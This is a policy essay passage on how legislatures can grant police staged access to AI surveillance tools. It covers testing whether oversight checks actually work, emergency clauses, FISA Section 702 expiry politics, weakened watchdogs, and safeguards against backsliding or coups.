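### Why must somebody test a check?

A legislature could enact all four checks quickly, but doing so may achieve nothing. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) explains that weak public bodies can survive by copying the outward form of bodies that work elsewhere without doing what those bodies do, a pattern it calls isomorphic mimicry.

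In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission to restore security and justice built a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique's reformed budget system averaged a B on donors' measures of its laws and procedures, but a C on what officials did in practice. In parts of rural India, researchers found 48 percent of teachers absent in 1996. The government then launched a national program with more money, hiring and training, but the preliminary figure from a return visit in 2008 was still 48 percent.

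Rich countries can have the same problem. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches for Americans in Section 702 data were "over 99 percent compliant". Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that this figure leaves out the unlogged searches that analysts reportedly ran through filters. The article argues against renewing the law as it stands, but it is right about the figure, because a compliance rate covers only logged searches.

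The legislature in the example can ask for four figures, but each can mislead and so needs a test. The share of requests refused may be low because the police apply carefully or because judges approve everything. Testers can find out which by submitting flawed applications, with the consent of the court's president. They should also submit sound ones to check that the court doesn't refuse everything. The number of inspections is weaker evidence than the number of hidden faults the inspectors found. A complaints body may uphold no complaints because none has merit, or because victims don't know that police searched their records, so the service has to notify people once an investigation ends. The time taken to obtain records is the hardest figure to fake because the inspectors measure it themselves.

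Testing whether judges catch flawed applications takes many cases. A court that misses 14 percent of them would still catch all 20 in a test about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Judges would have to catch about 60 in a row to lower the highest plausible miss rate from 14 percent to 5 percent. A small country might need a year to submit that many flawed applications without its judges realizing they are tests.

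A sound institution can also fail because it has too much to do. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing. If three judges can each review five applications properly a day, the court can handle about 3,300 in a year of 220 working days. The law should cap the service's searches at that number and raise the cap only when the court gets more judges.

### War at stage one

Suppose war breaks out while the service is still working on closed cases, and ministers want to search everybody's records for saboteurs. The best response is an emergency clause that legislators write in peacetime, because a government at war would repeal or ignore a flat ban. The clause would let the service start on named suspects at once if it applies to a judge within a day, much as European police may do with live facial recognition. A search for unknown people would need a vote of the legislature and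 would end after 14 days.

Logging and oversight by the inspectorate continue throughout. Vaintrob recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to apply and stay in place during a crisis, and these two take the service almost no time.

Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. South Africa's constitution addresses this by making later extensions harder to pass. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and later ones need 60 percent. France had no such rising threshold after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended the state of emergency six times, and by the time it ended two years later, Parliament had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

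Even a rising majority requirement has limits, because legislators under bombardment may vote for anything, and a long war would probably lead them to open every stage. The emergency clause also sends applications to an untested court. Testers can start in the first week, but the court will approve some bad applications before their results arrive. The only adequate response to either problem is to start building the court before anyone needs it.

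### Do expiry dates work?

Many surveillance powers expire unless legislators renew them, which should give those who want better checks some leverage. The history of Section 702 suggests that how much leverage they get depends on what happens immediately after a power expires.

In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. When the bill reached the Senate, FISA Section 702 was hours from lapsing, and the administration and congressional leaders told senators to oppose every amendment. The warrant requirement lost 42 to 50. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which supported the requirement, argues in EIN Presswire's *FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed But Not Denied* that many senators voted no only to avoid the lapse. The deadline therefore hurt the reformers. But to pass the bill, House leaders had to accept an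 expiry date only two years away, which soon gave the reformers another chance.

That expiry date let Congress consider who would hold the power, whereas a permanent law would have left Democrats with no extension to withhold. In 2026, according to the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, negotiators were "on the cusp" of an extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that Democratic support then collapsed.

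Section 702 lapsed on June 12 while the war with Iran was intensifying. Days earlier, the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) had quoted a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the power would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality". In November, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case internet companies stopped cooperating.

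The warnings may have been right about a real shutdown, but one hasn't happened yet because the court's approval runs until March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government would generally need an individual order for each target, and a judge would have to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Seeking individual orders for all of them would take 1,400 applications every working day for a year. Two Republican committee chairmen had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

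An expiry date that would end all access is hard to use, because legislators who want better checks don't want to leave the police without the service. In the staged design, when a stage expires, the service returns to the stage below. If legislators don't renew the search for unknown persons, the police can still investigate suspects and their contacts. Legislators might be willing to let a single stage expire. They should also vote on the checks some months before they vote on renewal, so that nobody can use the deadline to rule out amendments.

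### A rival without limits

If a rival state gives its police every record and the best available model, with no court involved, profiling its own residents will help its government stay in power but do little to help it defeat anyone abroad. The stages cover only what the police do to residents, so the army's network defenders can adopt AI under different conditions and at a different speed.

The argument is stronger for counterespionage. The rival's agents use phones and bank cards in the democracy, and a service that could search for unknown persons might find some of them sooner. The legislature can shorten the delay without skipping the tests by giving the inspectorate 90 days and enough money to finish each one, and by letting officers practice later stages on made-up records. Rivalry shouldn't trigger the emergency clause, though, because there is always a rival and the emergency would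 never end.

Even with staged access, a plot may succeed that a less restricted service would have stopped, and legislators cannot test in advance how many such plots there will be. They have to weigh that risk against the danger that their own police pose, and reasonable people will weigh it differently.

### When the overseer fails

Governments can also disable an oversight body without abolishing it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and its members can read classified files on surveillance. In 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer open or close projects, The Record reported. In April 2026 its staff still published a report on Section 702 that praised the program and warned that the FBI might be searching its data for Americans too rarely, according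 to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

The board says its staff followed rules that a full board adopted in 2024. The warning may be correct, since checks can make officers too timid. But the members most likely to dispute the finding were gone, so the report carries little weight as oversight.

The surveillance agencies kept their powers when the board lost its quorum. The staged design instead requires the inspectorate to confirm every month that it has enough members, money and records to do its work. If no confirmation arrives, the stage closes, so a minister who withholds these resources also cuts off police access to the capability.

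That rule doesn't help if a government fills the inspectorate with loyalists who sign on time. Having different bodies choose the inspectors, judges and testers would help, as would publishing the test results. The law may limit such arrangements. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a district court ruled for two of the dismissed board members, but that the D.C. Circuit was still hearing the case in November 2026. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss officers who wield executive power. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that this keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Victory! SCOTUS Upends Humphrey's Executor, Restores President's Power to Remove Officers* (2026).

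That is a serious democratic argument for most agencies, but it works badly for an inspector whose job is to catch wrongdoing by the president's staff. An American version of the design would therefore do better to rely on courts and on auditors who work for Congress. No arrangement of overseers is adequate if one party controls the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of judges.

### A government that passes every test and then turns

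A country could reach the fourth stage honestly and, five years later, elect a government that starts replacing judges and cutting the inspectorate's budget. Grantors should expect this possibility, since the Africa Center estimates that even genuine periods of democratization slide back at least half the time. An old democracy is probably safer, but civil liberties groups raised the same concern about the United States in a November letter, writing that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*).

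The best defense is to leave the next government little to inherit. The service deletes linked records when an order ends, and the raw records stay with the companies and cities that collected them. Closing events end access automatically, so a government that wants to keep it has to repeal the law in public, which gives opponents, courts and foreign partners some warning. But a majority can repeal an ordinary law, and a constitutional rule lasts only as long as judges will enforce it. A government that wins those votes and controls the courts can defeat the design.

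A coup gives less warning. Soldiers can seize police computers within an hour, and a model installed on them would keep working for the soldiers. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they inherited fingerprint and iris databases that foreign donors had helped to build. Hosted access or an expiring license would let someone beyond the soldiers' reach cut off the model. Keeping records scattered among phone companies and banks would also slow the soldiers, because any of these companies could stall, as officers did in Seoul. If the soldiers capture machines holding both the weights and the records, there is no adequate remedy.

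The Africa Center finds that more than two-thirds of reversed democratic transitions revive within three years, and that security reform makes relatively more progress the second time. A returning government should start again with closed cases, because the judges and inspectors involved in its earlier tests may have left. It could move through the stages faster if the inspectorate kept its methods and some of its staff.

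### Who the grantor is

The stages so far assume that a national legislature sets them. A legislature has the widest choice of tools, including control over the budgets of the service and its inspectors, but its majority party often runs the police as well. Letting opposition members choose the testers would help, and a majority that expects to lose power someday has a reason to agree.

A supplier can't create a court and has no mandate to assess one. It could sensibly let police use its system first on closed cases, then on named suspects with proof of a court order, and allow wider use only with a public certificate from the country's own inspectorate. But a competitor may offer the police more, and in the United States the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it risky for a supplier to enforce even a contract that lists every event that would end access.

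A foreign government that grants access faces the greatest risk of mimicry, because the recipient knows which institutions it wants to see. Pritchett and colleagues discuss a form of aid, Cash on Delivery, in which donors pay for results that a third party has verified and let the recipient choose the methods. By the same logic, a foreign grantor would open the contacts stage when independent examiners confirm that records reach inspectors within two days, not when the recipient passes a law. The grantor may want the police's intelligence too much to close a stage, as Washington's handling of the Leahy laws suggests, so the examiners should publish their results. The recipient may also refuse foreign examiners, as Italy refused to let Paragon look into its spyware records. Yet a foreign government that hosts the AI is the grantor best placed to cut off access after a coup.
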